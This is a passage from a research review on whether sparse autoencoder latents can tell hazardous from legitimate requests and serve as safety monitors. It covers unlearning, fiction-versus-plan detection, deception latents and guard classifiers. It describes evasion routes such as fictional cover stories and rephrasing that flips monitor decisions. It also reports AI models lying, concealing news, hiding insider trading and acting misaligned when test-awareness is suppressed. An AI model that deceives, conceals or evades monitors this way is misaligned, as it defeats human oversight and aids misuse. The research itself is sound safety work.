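Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, ran the test that the others lacked. They selected latents that fire on expert virology papers but not on general biology papers, then retrained the model to suppress these latents on the virology and leave its activations on the general biology unchanged. They then measured its accuracy on high-school and college biology.

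| Study and model | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Subjects used to check side effects | Accuracy on those subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 59% → 27% | General, mostly not biology | 57% → 54% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 100% → 30% | General, no biology | 100% → 99% |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 31% | School and college biology | 77% → 74% |
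| Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 30% | School and college biology | 55% → 54% |

The second row starts at 100% because Muhamed and colleagues counted only questions that the original model always answered correctly. On Llama, RMU lowered the biology score from 77% to 68%, about three times the loss from suppressing latents. This is the best evidence that a dictionary can separate hazardous from ordinary biology well enough to affect what a model does.

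Exam scores may understate the damage, though. Ashuach and colleagues also had a language model rate the fluency of texts on subjects such as genetics and infection. On a scale from 0 to 2, Llama's average fell from 1.24 to 0.77. The retraining also protected general biology directly, so the latents are not the only reason it was spared.

The latents that the method suppressed mostly concerned viruses and disease transmission, and those it spared concerned anatomy or research methods. The two groups therefore differ in subject and level. Two of the suppressed latents in Gemma also had misleading descriptions in a public catalog, so a safety team that searched it by keyword would have missed them. One was described as being about flowers but also fired on viral replication, and the other was described as being about financial crises but also fired on poisoning and terrorism.

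Someone who designs vaccines needs much of the expert virology that the method removes, and even a perfect score in these experiments would not solve that problem. The experiments use multiple-choice questions, which involve no user with a reason for asking, so they can test whether latents separate kinds of knowledge but not whether they separate reasons for wanting it.

One response is to control who gets the knowledge instead of trying to identify the purpose from the text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that does not use SAEs. During training, text about virology updates only a separate group of neurons, which a developer can later delete. Deleting these neurons removed the model's ability to predict virology text about as effectively as leaving that text out of training, without harming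 general performance. A developer could give the complete model to a vetted laboratory and the reduced one to the public.

The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model it offers. They also warn that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two. If so, an SAE could not separate them either.

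### How far biology can stand in for chemistry

No published experiment appears to have tested whether SAE latents separate legitimate from harmful chemistry requests. The WMDP benchmark has a chemistry part, but Farrell and colleagues excluded it because their models had learned less of the material. Dictionaries for language models contain latents for most common chemical elements, and Koriagin and colleagues added latents for more specialized subjects, but these latents indicate only the topic.

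Other work applies SAEs to models that read molecular structures instead of ordinary language. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) predicted whether compounds are toxic. A classifier using 19 latents was as accurate as one using the raw activations of 213 neurons. Latents were also far better at detecting rare structures. One identified a chemical group found in 0.1% of the training molecules without error, while the best neuron had an F1 score of 0.06.

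*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) found that latents predicted 16 of 21 drug-related properties better than both the model's raw activations and standard chemical descriptors. Results for proteins are less consistent. On 275 sequences, latents from one layer of a protein-design model separated virulent from harmless proteins with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for raw activations. The margin of error was about 0.10, and in most other layers the raw activations did better.

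These results are encouraging for rare concepts, because a dangerous property can be concentrated in a few latents even when few examples have it. But they are not evidence that latents can distinguish legitimate purposes from harmful ones, since a compound is equally toxic whether a poison-control center or a poisoner asks about it.

Some findings from biology should carry over to chemistry. Dictionaries favor common concepts in any field, and a classifier trained on synthetic chemistry prompts could just as easily learn to treat academic formatting as a sign of legitimacy. The numerical results are less likely to carry over because general dictionaries reconstruct chemistry text unusually poorly, so a detector built on one might start with less information than the biology results suggest. Rules about chemistry can also depend on the level of detail, as OpenAI's rule on methamphetamine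 does. The biology experiments compared different subjects or levels of expertise, and none of them varied the amount of practical detail in otherwise identical requests.

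## Fiction, role-play and actual plans

A novelist and a poisoner may both ask for a scene in which a cook poisons a dinner guest. One question is whether the user sincerely wants a story or is using it as cover for a real request. People often confuse this with the question of whether a model that writes something false is deceiving someone or writing lines for a character who deceives.

In principle, latents have a better chance of answering the question about the model than the one about the user. A dictionary can distinguish the novelist from the poisoner only if they write different things, because the model computes the same activations for identical text. But when a model states something false, its activations may reflect that it has information to the contrary, even if an honest answer would have used the same words.

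### When the story is a cover

A latent that fires on fiction would help a monitor apply some rules but not others. It would help with Anthropic's exemption for parody and satire, which depends on whether the text is openly fictional. OpenAI's rule against methamphetamine recipes applies whatever reason the user gives, and a recipe works just as well if a character in a novel recites it. To apply that rule, a monitor needs latents for quantities, temperatures and steps, and should ignore the one for fiction.

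A fictional frame is also easy to add. Suppose 1,000 requests a day activate a poisoning latent, 980 from writers and 20 from people with real plans. A monitor could exempt every request that also activates a fiction latent. Suppose the fiction latent fires on 95% of the writers' requests and, at first, on 10% of the requests from people with real plans. Once people with real plans learn to mention a novel, it fires on 95% of their requests too.

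| Rule | Alerts per day | Real plans flagged | Real plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Exemption, before people adapt | 67 | 18 | 2 |
| Exemption, after people adapt | 50 | 1 | 19 |

At first, the exemption raises the share of alerts that flag actual plans from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 4. After people adapt, the share falls back to 1 in 50, and the monitor misses almost every plan.

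A detector that combined the poisoning latent with latents for usable detail would be harder to evade, because a poisoner needs the detail. Existing datasets do not test this combination. Smith and colleagues put role-play framings around harmful requests, and Wu and Wei's jailbreak pairs keep one template and change the request inside it. Neither dataset compares a story with a plan for the same act.

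### Latents for fictional and staged scenarios

The most detailed evidence on fiction latents comes from tests of a model's own conduct. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and safety, researchers examined activations while the model worked through invented scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. In one, company emails give it an opportunity for blackmail.

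The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot of the model with the final one. Latents for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity on these scenarios had grown most. The blackmail emails activated a latent for fake or suspicious content and another for fictional content and entities, although such scenarios are meant to seem real. So a latent can fire on signs of fiction even when the text isn't labeled as fiction. This is only indirect evidence about users, because a cover story does the opposite and presents a real request as fiction.

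The latents also don't divide the subject as a policy would. The one for fake or suspicious content makes the model more likely to write "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", so it seems to mix invention with crime. The researchers found six more related latents, with names such as "Fantasy / fiction", "Fictional / hypothetical" and "Living in a simulation or dream". On scenarios about financial crime, the latent whose activation increased most was one they had hand-labeled as sexual role-play, which suggests that the label is too narrow. The next two were for harmful "how to" requests and fake content. Latents for role-play, harmful requests and fake content can therefore become more active on the same texts, but we can't tell from the ranking whether a combination of them would separate stories from plans.

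To test whether these representations affect behavior, Anthropic suppressed them by pushing the activations in the opposite direction at every token. The team did this for ten latents and for four contrast vectors, which do not come from an SAE. A contrast vector is the difference between the activations on two opposite prompts, such as

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{x}(\text{"The following is a fictional scenario."}) - \mathbf{x}(\text{"The following is a real scenario."})$$

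Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of three sets of scenarios, and in two of them it nearly always remarked that it might be in a test.

| Scenarios | Remarked on a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
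| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic set, the researchers also suppressed ten random latents equally strongly, and the model took no misaligned actions. The strength of the suppression alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in misbehavior. Even after the largest increase, the model misbehaved slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of these scenarios.

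In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the latent for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behavior. In one conversation, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that doing so broke the rules. Anthropic favors the explanation that recognizing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The researchers could not rule out that some of the directions combine fiction with ethics, so that suppressing them would weaken both.

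These experiments are direct evidence that the latents influence the model's behavior, but monitoring requires latents that predict it. To test for this, the researchers sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot without suppressing anything. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four latents from the snapshot comparison separated good conduct from bad weakly, but better than chance.

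The effect of suppressing a model's representation of fiction also varies between models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a similar experiment that used only contrast vectors. Suppressing the fictional-versus-real direction had a small effect. Suppressing the direction that contrasts being tested with having a conversation moderately increased misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Anthropic suggests that reasoning about whether it is being tested may simply be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, signs that a scenario is staged can be a reason for suspicion, and a monitor that became more lenient when it detected them would make more mistakes.

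Anthropic did not use any of these latents to classify users' requests, nor did it compare stories with matching plans. A direct test would describe each dangerous act both as a fictional scene and as a real plan, each with and without usable instructions, and keep the rest of the wording as similar as possible. Researchers could then check whether a few latents separate these versions as well as a dense probe does, at a low false-positive rate and on kinds of acts absent from the training data.

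### Characters who deceive and models that deceive

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* that fiction often depends on deception and unreliable narration, which developers train assistants to avoid. A latent for deception could therefore fire on much harmless writing.

Templeton and colleagues warned that a model can represent lying without lying itself. One of their latents in Claude 3 Sonnet is about biding one's time, and the examples that activate it most strongly include lines of dialogue about waiting years for revenge. These passages concern other people's schemes, so the latent is mostly evidence that the model represents the concept of deception.

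Such a latent can still affect the model's behavior. When the researchers set a latent for secrecy to five times its highest observed strength, the model planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user. This is evidence of what the latent can cause when forced, but it remains unclear whether the latent is active when the model deceives someone unprompted.

The researchers also examined one untrue statement that the model made without interference. Asked to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which a language model cannot do while the word remains in the conversation. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Setting this latent to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Artificially activating a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. This was a single prompt, and the researchers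 chose the first latent after seeing that it was active, so the result does not measure how well either latent would detect untruths.

Anthropic used an SAE with about 3 million latents for Claude Opus 4.5, and two of the latents illustrate the difficulty. One, for fraud or deception, often fired when a user asked the model to play a human character. It fired in an innocent exercise to help someone practice for a call center job. In another prompt, it fired on an instruction to write "empathetic, professional emails", before the prompt said that the recipients must believe they were talking to a human.

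A benign explanation is that the model was checking the role-play for deception so that it could refuse. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the role-play itself as deceptive. In either case, a monitor that used this latent as an alarm would flag people training for call-center work. The examples are direct evidence of false alarms, but Anthropic does not report how often false alarms occur.

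The other latent, for "holding back one's true thoughts", fired when the model did conceal something. In a simulated conversation, a search tool returned invented news that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model told the user about progress in the field but left out the news. Latents for prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) and for ignoring such text were also active, so the model probably took the news for an attack.

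Anthropic then monitored these latents on a random sample of training transcripts, which helped it find more cases of the same pattern. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. This is the most direct evidence here that a named latent can track a model's own concealment. But without counts of false alarms and misses, the latent's reliability in a monitor is unknown.

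The line between playing a character and behaving badly may be blurred inside a model. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes models trained only to write insecure code that sometimes produced fantasies about world domination on unrelated subjects. An SAE study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues linked this kind of change to latents for a "misaligned persona". A latent for villains could therefore indicate bad behavior outside fiction, so a monitor could not safely dismiss it as a sign of storytelling.

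### Lying to win a game

Testing deception latents requires undisputed lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) obtained them from a game in which players belong to secret factions. The prompt gives the model an invented record of five rounds and the start of a sixth. The model is the hidden leader of one faction and a candidate for president, and it wins if the others elect it. Two players demand to know which faction it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

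All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few to compare models reliably.

They then looked at latents whose automatic labels mentioned deception, in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents. Four of them, labeled for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in news, did not fire in most examples of lying. Only a latent for secrecy fired reliably. The paper gives no firing rates. It also does not compare the lies with honest answers in the same game, so even the secrecy latent may be responding to the game's hidden roles rather than to lying.

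A second experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game with snails and slugs. The researchers adjusted over 100 hand-picked latents related to deception, identity and concealment, turning them fully down or fully up. The model, which was secretly the leader of the slugs, generally kept claiming to be a snail. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some concepts.

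Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a latent for people who fall for tricks could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. As with the secrecy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, turning a latent up could cause deception, but turning one down rarely prevented it. Feature absorption could contribute, because suppressing a general deception latent would leave more specific ones in place.

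DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the labels may be wrong or that deception may be spread over many latents. Another possible explanation is that the latents track attempts to mislead a real user, in which case they should not activate here, because the lie deceives only simulated players. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and the person who wrote the prompt knows which side the model is on.

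That explanation does not fit all the evidence. The same four latents were mostly inactive on selected examples from an earlier study, in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, hid insider trading from its managers. Gemma was only reading those lies, so one might expect a latent for knowing about deception to activate. Inaccurate labels, or latents that fail to activate in many relevant cases, would explain both results more simply.

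The paper's more positive result comes from 149 prompts about insider trading. Plots of all the latents together appeared to separate cases where Llama made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. The latents that differed most between the two groups included ones for quantities in structured data, securities regulation and financial transactions, and none of those listed concerned dishonesty. These latents may therefore distinguish texts about trading from refusals. The paper reports no accuracy on new examples, so this is weak evidence that latents can detect deception without relying on labels.

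### The same denial from two models

A cleaner test would compare a lie with an honest statement in the same words. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues did this with probes on raw activations (*Telling FIBS*, 2026). They used two models, only one of which had a particular hidden goal. Both models denied having the goal, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure.

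The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Most of the statements in its training data contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so it probably did not just learn to tell the two models apart. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so a weak probe can miss a distinction that the activations contain.

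They define a knowing falsehood as an assertion that the model believes is false. A villain's lie in a novel would presumably not count, because the model writes the line without asserting it. The denial experiment did not test this, since neither model was telling a story.

The probe result is strong evidence that activations can distinguish a lie from an honest answer, but only indirect evidence about dictionaries. The probe is a small neural network that combines six layers and many tokens. A latent in an ordinary SAE reads one layer at one token, so it might capture only part of the distinction. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test such a latent.

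## Safety monitors built from sparse latents

To turn latents into a monitor, a team must choose which ones to watch, combine their activations into a score and set a threshold. Each step can blur a distinction that the latents preserve. The monitors built in 2025 and 2026 mostly detect broad categories such as "unsafe".

### Stopping a reply while the model writes it

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can interrupt a chatbot mid-reply. Guard models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Many classify a reply only once it is complete, when the user may already have read it. Those that classify every token usually need training data labeled token by token. Such labels are expensive, and whether a token is harmful often depends on words far from it.

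NExT-Guard needs labels only for whole texts. It reads latents from Qwen3Guard-8B, an Alibaba guard model that normally judges complete texts, and works in four steps:

1. The researchers run labeled safe and unsafe texts through the model and record each latent's maximum strength in each text.
2. They score each latent $j$ by how well it separates the two groups, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those maximums:

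$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

3. They keep the latents with the highest scores, typically 32.
4. As the chatbot writes, the monitor adds up the strengths of these latents on each token $t$, weighted by their scores, and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold:

$$c_t = \sum_{j} s_j\, f_j(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

The scoring formula favors broad latents. Suppose a counterfeiting latent fires at strength 10 on every text about counterfeiting and never on a safe text. If those texts make up 2% of the unsafe ones, the latent's mean on unsafe texts is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 1.4, so its score is 0.14. A vaguer crime latent that fires at strength 10 on 60% of unsafe texts scores much higher, at 0.45, even though it also fires at that strength on 20% of safe texts.

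Evidence that a text is harmless also can't lower the total $c_t$, because all the selected latents have positive scores. A latent for theaters or vaccine research, for example, can't offset the harm latents. The monitor can pass a prop maker's conversation and still flag a counterfeiter's only if the harm latents fire less on the prop maker's.

### A high average with one unusual test

Fang and colleagues compared NExT-Guard with trained guard models on three sets of user prompts and three sets of chatbot replies. These are the F1 scores, on a scale where 100 is perfect, with the best competing model for each test:

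| Test | NExT-Guard | Best guard that scores each token | Best guard that reads the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Aegis | 88.9 | 76.2 | 87.9 |
| Prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 86.3 |
| Prompts, SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Replies, SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Replies, BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Replies, Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 86.3 |

NExT-Guard averages 84.3 on replies, compared with 77.0 for the best competitor that scores each token. But that lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets of replies, NExT-Guard averages about 82 and the same competitor about 84.

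The SafeRLHF result may partly reflect a difference in standards. Each competing guard applies its developer's idea of what is unsafe, while NExT-Guard's latents were chosen using labels from the training portions of public safety datasets. The paper doesn't list these datasets, but if SafeRLHF was among them, the chosen latents may reflect its standard. The paper also doesn't compare NExT-Guard with a dense probe trained on the same labels, so we can't tell how much of its success depends on the SAE.

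Safety training of the underlying model seems to matter less than the choice of layer. F1 was still between 80 and 85 on three datasets when the latents came from the ordinary Qwen3-8B model instead of the guard, but it was about 20 points higher at layer 18 than at layer 9.

None of these tests isolates harmless texts on sensitive subjects, and an F1 score doesn't determine how many false alarms a monitor raises. If half the texts in a test are unsafe, a monitor with an F1 of 84 could catch 75% of the unsafe texts and flag about 4% of the safe ones, or catch 95% and flag about 31%. A monitor that flagged every text would score 67. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that even their strongest latents may fire on safe texts but do not report how often.

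NExT-Guard did test whether its monitor stops a reply at the right point. Annotators marked the harmful tokens in 300 replies where these were easy to locate. The monitor tended to intervene near the first marked token, while two trained guards often intervened too early, apparently because they reacted to isolated keywords. This is good evidence that latents can locate harmful content within a text. But all the replies contained harmful content, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would treat a nurse's question about overdoses or a scene from a crime novel.

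### Why nearly every latent fell into one category

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a guardrail, also called ConceptGuard, that blocks requests according to explicit rules about latents. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,500 harmful prompts that GPT-4.1 had turned into indirect questions.

Only 473 latents were active enough to study. The researchers set aside 339 of them as "junk" because these latents responded to punctuation, common words or boilerplate. For example, one fired on "here" in the opening phrase that every prompt shared. The remaining 134 latents responded to meaningful content.

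To categorize the 134 latents, the researchers listed the categories of the prompts behind each latent's ten strongest firings. The list included "illegal and dangerous activities" for 131 latents, hate speech and discrimination for 87, privacy for 74 and misinformation for 70. The average latent belonged to about three categories.

The counting method explains much of what makes the dictionary look very coarse. The largest category covers dozens of labels, from shoplifting and gambling to terrorism, and Aswal and Hudelot attribute the high count to this imbalance in their data. If a third of the prompts belonged to that category, a latent that fired on ten prompts at random would have a 98% chance of firing on at least one from the category, which matches the share the researchers found. The count is therefore weak evidence that each latent represents crime in general, since a latent that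 responds specifically to money laundering could be placed in the same category as one for arson.

The experiment does show that a category name can give a reviewer little information. A rule based on "illegal and dangerous activities" would include nearly every meaningful latent, so an alarm would not indicate whether the problem was drugs, fraud or violence. Training also put little pressure on the SAE to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because its training text contained no harmless requests.

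The researchers tested several blocking rules on 250 harmful prompts and 250 general-purpose questions written by GPT-4.1:

| Rule or model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any meaningful latent fires strongly | 93% | 91% |
| At least eight strong firings in the prompt | 83% | 41% |
| At least eight latents fire strongly on one token | 79% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a trained guard model | 39% | 0% |

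The rule that requires eight latents on one token had the best balance, but it would still block about 21.6% of harmless requests. Ordinary questions are also easier to classify than the hard negatives a real service receives. Llama Guard blocks far fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, so the table doesn't establish which method would be more accurate at the same false-positive rate.

A larger dictionary in a different kind of model also produced a broad latent. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score chatbot replies during training. It ranked 16,384 latents by how differently they fired on preferred and rejected replies. The top latent responded to harmful, explicit and discriminatory content alike. *SAFER* used its safety latents to find training examples worth removing, where a broad latent is less of a problem than in a monitor.

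### How an added sentence changes the latents

Users can phrase the same request in many ways, and a monitor should give the same answer each time. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested how much latents change when the wording or context does. They used 27 SAEs from eight language models and changed each of 1,000 prompts in six ways. In every version, they read the latents at the end of a phrase that stayed the same.

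The researchers looked for latents that changed substantially and in a consistent direction across different versions of the same kind of prompt edit. In all 27 SAEs, adding context or a wrapper around the prompt shifted these latents more, on average, than editing punctuation or replacing words. The same was true for each of the 1,000 prompts when the results were averaged over the SAEs.

They also trained classifiers on latents to detect harmful requests, using 1,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, half of them harmful. One classifier used latents from Gemma 3 4B and the other from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers kept the classifiers fixed and changed the test prompts in the same six ways. The table gives the overlap in active latents from the 1,000-prompt experiment, where 100% would mean that exactly the same latents were active, and the share of the classifiers' decisions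 that flipped:

| Change | Example | Overlap in active latents | Decisions flipped, Gemma | Decisions flipped, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about a closed office window | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting context | A note to ignore a remark about bicycles | 36% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction wrapper | A request to restate and answer the prompt | 39% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
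| Format wrapper | The label "Prompt:" | 38% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 69% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Word replacement | A different first name | 78% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

The classifiers' AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every change, so AUROC alone would not show how many individual decisions flipped. Some flips corrected an earlier mistake, but a user who rephrased a blocked request several times would have several chances to get it through.

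A large change in the latents does not necessarily flip a decision. Extra punctuation changed far fewer latents than the format wrapper did, yet it flipped slightly more decisions on Llama. Because the classifiers are linear, Mei and Ma could calculate exactly how much each latent contributed to a change in score. If $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ after scaling and $w_i$ is its weight, then

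$$\text{change in score} = \sum_i w_i \left(f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i^{\text{old}}\right).$$

Take an invented request for counterfeit money that scores 0.5 above the threshold. The user adds an unrelated sentence, and four latents respond as follows:

| Latent | Change in strength | Weight | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal goods | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.40 |
| Request for instructions | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.30 |
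| Office buildings | +2.0 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| Violence | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The score falls by 0.6, from 0.5 above the threshold to 0.1 below it, so the monitor misses the request. The latent that changes most has little effect on the score because its weight is small, and the latent with the largest weight doesn't change. A request that started 1.0 above the threshold would still have triggered an alarm after the same drop.

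Looking only at the largest weights can therefore miss the latents responsible for a mistake. In the actual classifiers, the latents that consistently changed contributed about twice as much, on average, as those with the largest weights. Resetting about 20 of these latents to their original strengths inside the classifier reversed 72% of the errors on changed prompts. An auditor could use this method to find out why a rephrased request got through, but a live monitor usually couldn't because it would need the original version for comparison.

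On Gemma, context and wrappers pushed scores toward "harmful" more than local edits did, for both harmless and harmful prompts. A monitor could therefore raise more false alarms on harmless requests with extra context, such as when a legitimate user adds a sentence about their job or their novel to explain an alarming question.

These results do not prove that the SAE causes the instability. A model's activations at a word depend on the text before it, so some change in the latents is expected and even useful. The main experiments did not include a dense probe on the same activations, and such a probe might have flipped just as often. They also tested changes that should leave the request's meaning mostly intact, not changes from a legitimate purpose to a harmful one.

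### Personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented production monitor built from latents has a much narrower task. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system that finds personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, so that Rakuten can remove it before further processing. Goodfire calls the system the first known use of SAEs for guardrails in a business.

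The monitor runs messages through a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and reads latents from a dictionary of 32,768. A classifier then labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the classifier only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

On real data, classifiers using latents found more of the personal information than those using raw activations, including attention probes. Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, saw an early SAE advantage shrink against attention probes. Goodfire suggests possible reasons for the difference, including the large gap between synthetic and real messages, the Japanese text, and a relatively narrow dictionary with less feature splitting. On English-only data from the same source as the training examples, classifiers using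 raw activations did better.

A smaller language model that the team fine-tuned for the task matched the latents at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and beat them when finding at least half of an item was enough. But the latent-based monitor cost 10 to 500 times less than using a commercial language model with similar accuracy. Most of this saving comes from reading a small model's activations, so a dense probe would offer it too.

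Distinguishing four types of personal information is easier than drawing the distinctions in many safety policies, even though the four types may sound finer than "unsafe". Phone numbers and email addresses have recognizable forms, and the monitor doesn't have to identify why someone included them. It would flag both a customer's own delivery address and an address that a stalker had found, which is right for Rakuten because both are personal data.

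### Other monitors from 2026

In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built a monitor that labels each token of a reply with one of seven business topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare. A company could use it to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. They trained it on 10,000 synthetic conversations and used 150 latents from each of ten layers of Gemma 3 models.

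On the 4-billion-parameter model, three types of classifier had average F1 scores between 95.0 and 96.4 when trained on SAE latents chosen with a simple statistical test on the topic labels. They scored between 94.9 and 97.5 with raw activations, so the SAE was unnecessary for accuracy. Choosing latents by total activation, without the topic labels, lowered one classifier's score to 87.4.

The monitor also had no option for text that fit none of its topics, so when the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, it usually labeled them as general news. A safety monitor with a fixed list of harms could similarly mislabel an unfamiliar harmless request as one of those harms. The topics are broad enough that a question about treating poisoning and one about causing it could both count as healthcare.

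Some laboratories use latents to monitor the model instead of the user. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company inspected the model with latents including "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "avoiding suspicion". These names are more specific than most policy categories, but a latent for backdoors might fire both when a model installs one and when it helps an engineer remove one.

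*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* combines SAEs with linear classifiers to estimate, token by token, whether a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. The monitor again covers a single category, which concerns the model's conduct rather than the user's purpose.

No laboratory appears to have reported in 2026 that it uses SAE latents to screen users' requests in production. The activation monitors that Anthropic and Google have described for this purpose are dense probes.

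### What latents add and what they cost

The main advantage of latents is that a reviewer can inspect an alarm. With NExT-Guard, the reviewer could see which of 32 latents fired and on which words. A dense probe can also score every token, but it doesn't divide the score into named parts. The advantage shrinks as the classifier becomes more complicated. Rakuten's monitor, for example, uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Goodfire says the latents are interpretable but does not report the analysis.

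Inspecting latents takes work even when they have clear names. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 2,000-token conversation produces 200,000 activations. A monitor avoids this by checking only a short list of latents, but then it can miss requests that activate others, including more specific ones that activate in place of a general latent.

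Needing fewer labels is a weaker argument for latents, because neither NExT-Guard nor a dense probe that takes its highest score over a text needs a label for every token. Latents may still help when a policy changes, because a team could drop the latent for a newly permitted subject without retraining a classifier. But to add an exemption for stage money, the team would need a latent that recognizes stage money and a rule that lowers the score when that latent is active.

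The amount of computation a monitor requires depends on the type of SAE. In Gemma Scope 2, each latent has its own fixed threshold, so a monitor can compute only the latents it uses. For their larger model, Mallagundla and Patel needed 3.8 million encoder weights instead of the 839 million parameters in the ten full SAEs. With the classifiers included, the total is 5.2 to 7.4 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for classifiers on raw activations. In a TopK dictionary, like the one NExT-Guard uses, the monitor has to compute all the latents to determine whether the 32 it uses are among the strongest.

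Training the dictionary adds further work unless a suitable public one exists. Fang and colleagues present reusing public dictionaries as an advantage of their method, but they report training an SAE on the guard model for their main experiment. A team that changes its language model may also need a new dictionary.

Goodfire itself now advises against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance, according to September 2026 guidance cited by Mallagundla and Patel. As a compromise, a dense probe could screen all traffic, with latents computed only for the conversations it flags. If the probe flagged 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's did in its month-long trial, the SAE would run on about one exchange in 18. Reviewers would have named latents to examine as evidence, but the SAE could not catch harmful requests that the probe missed.
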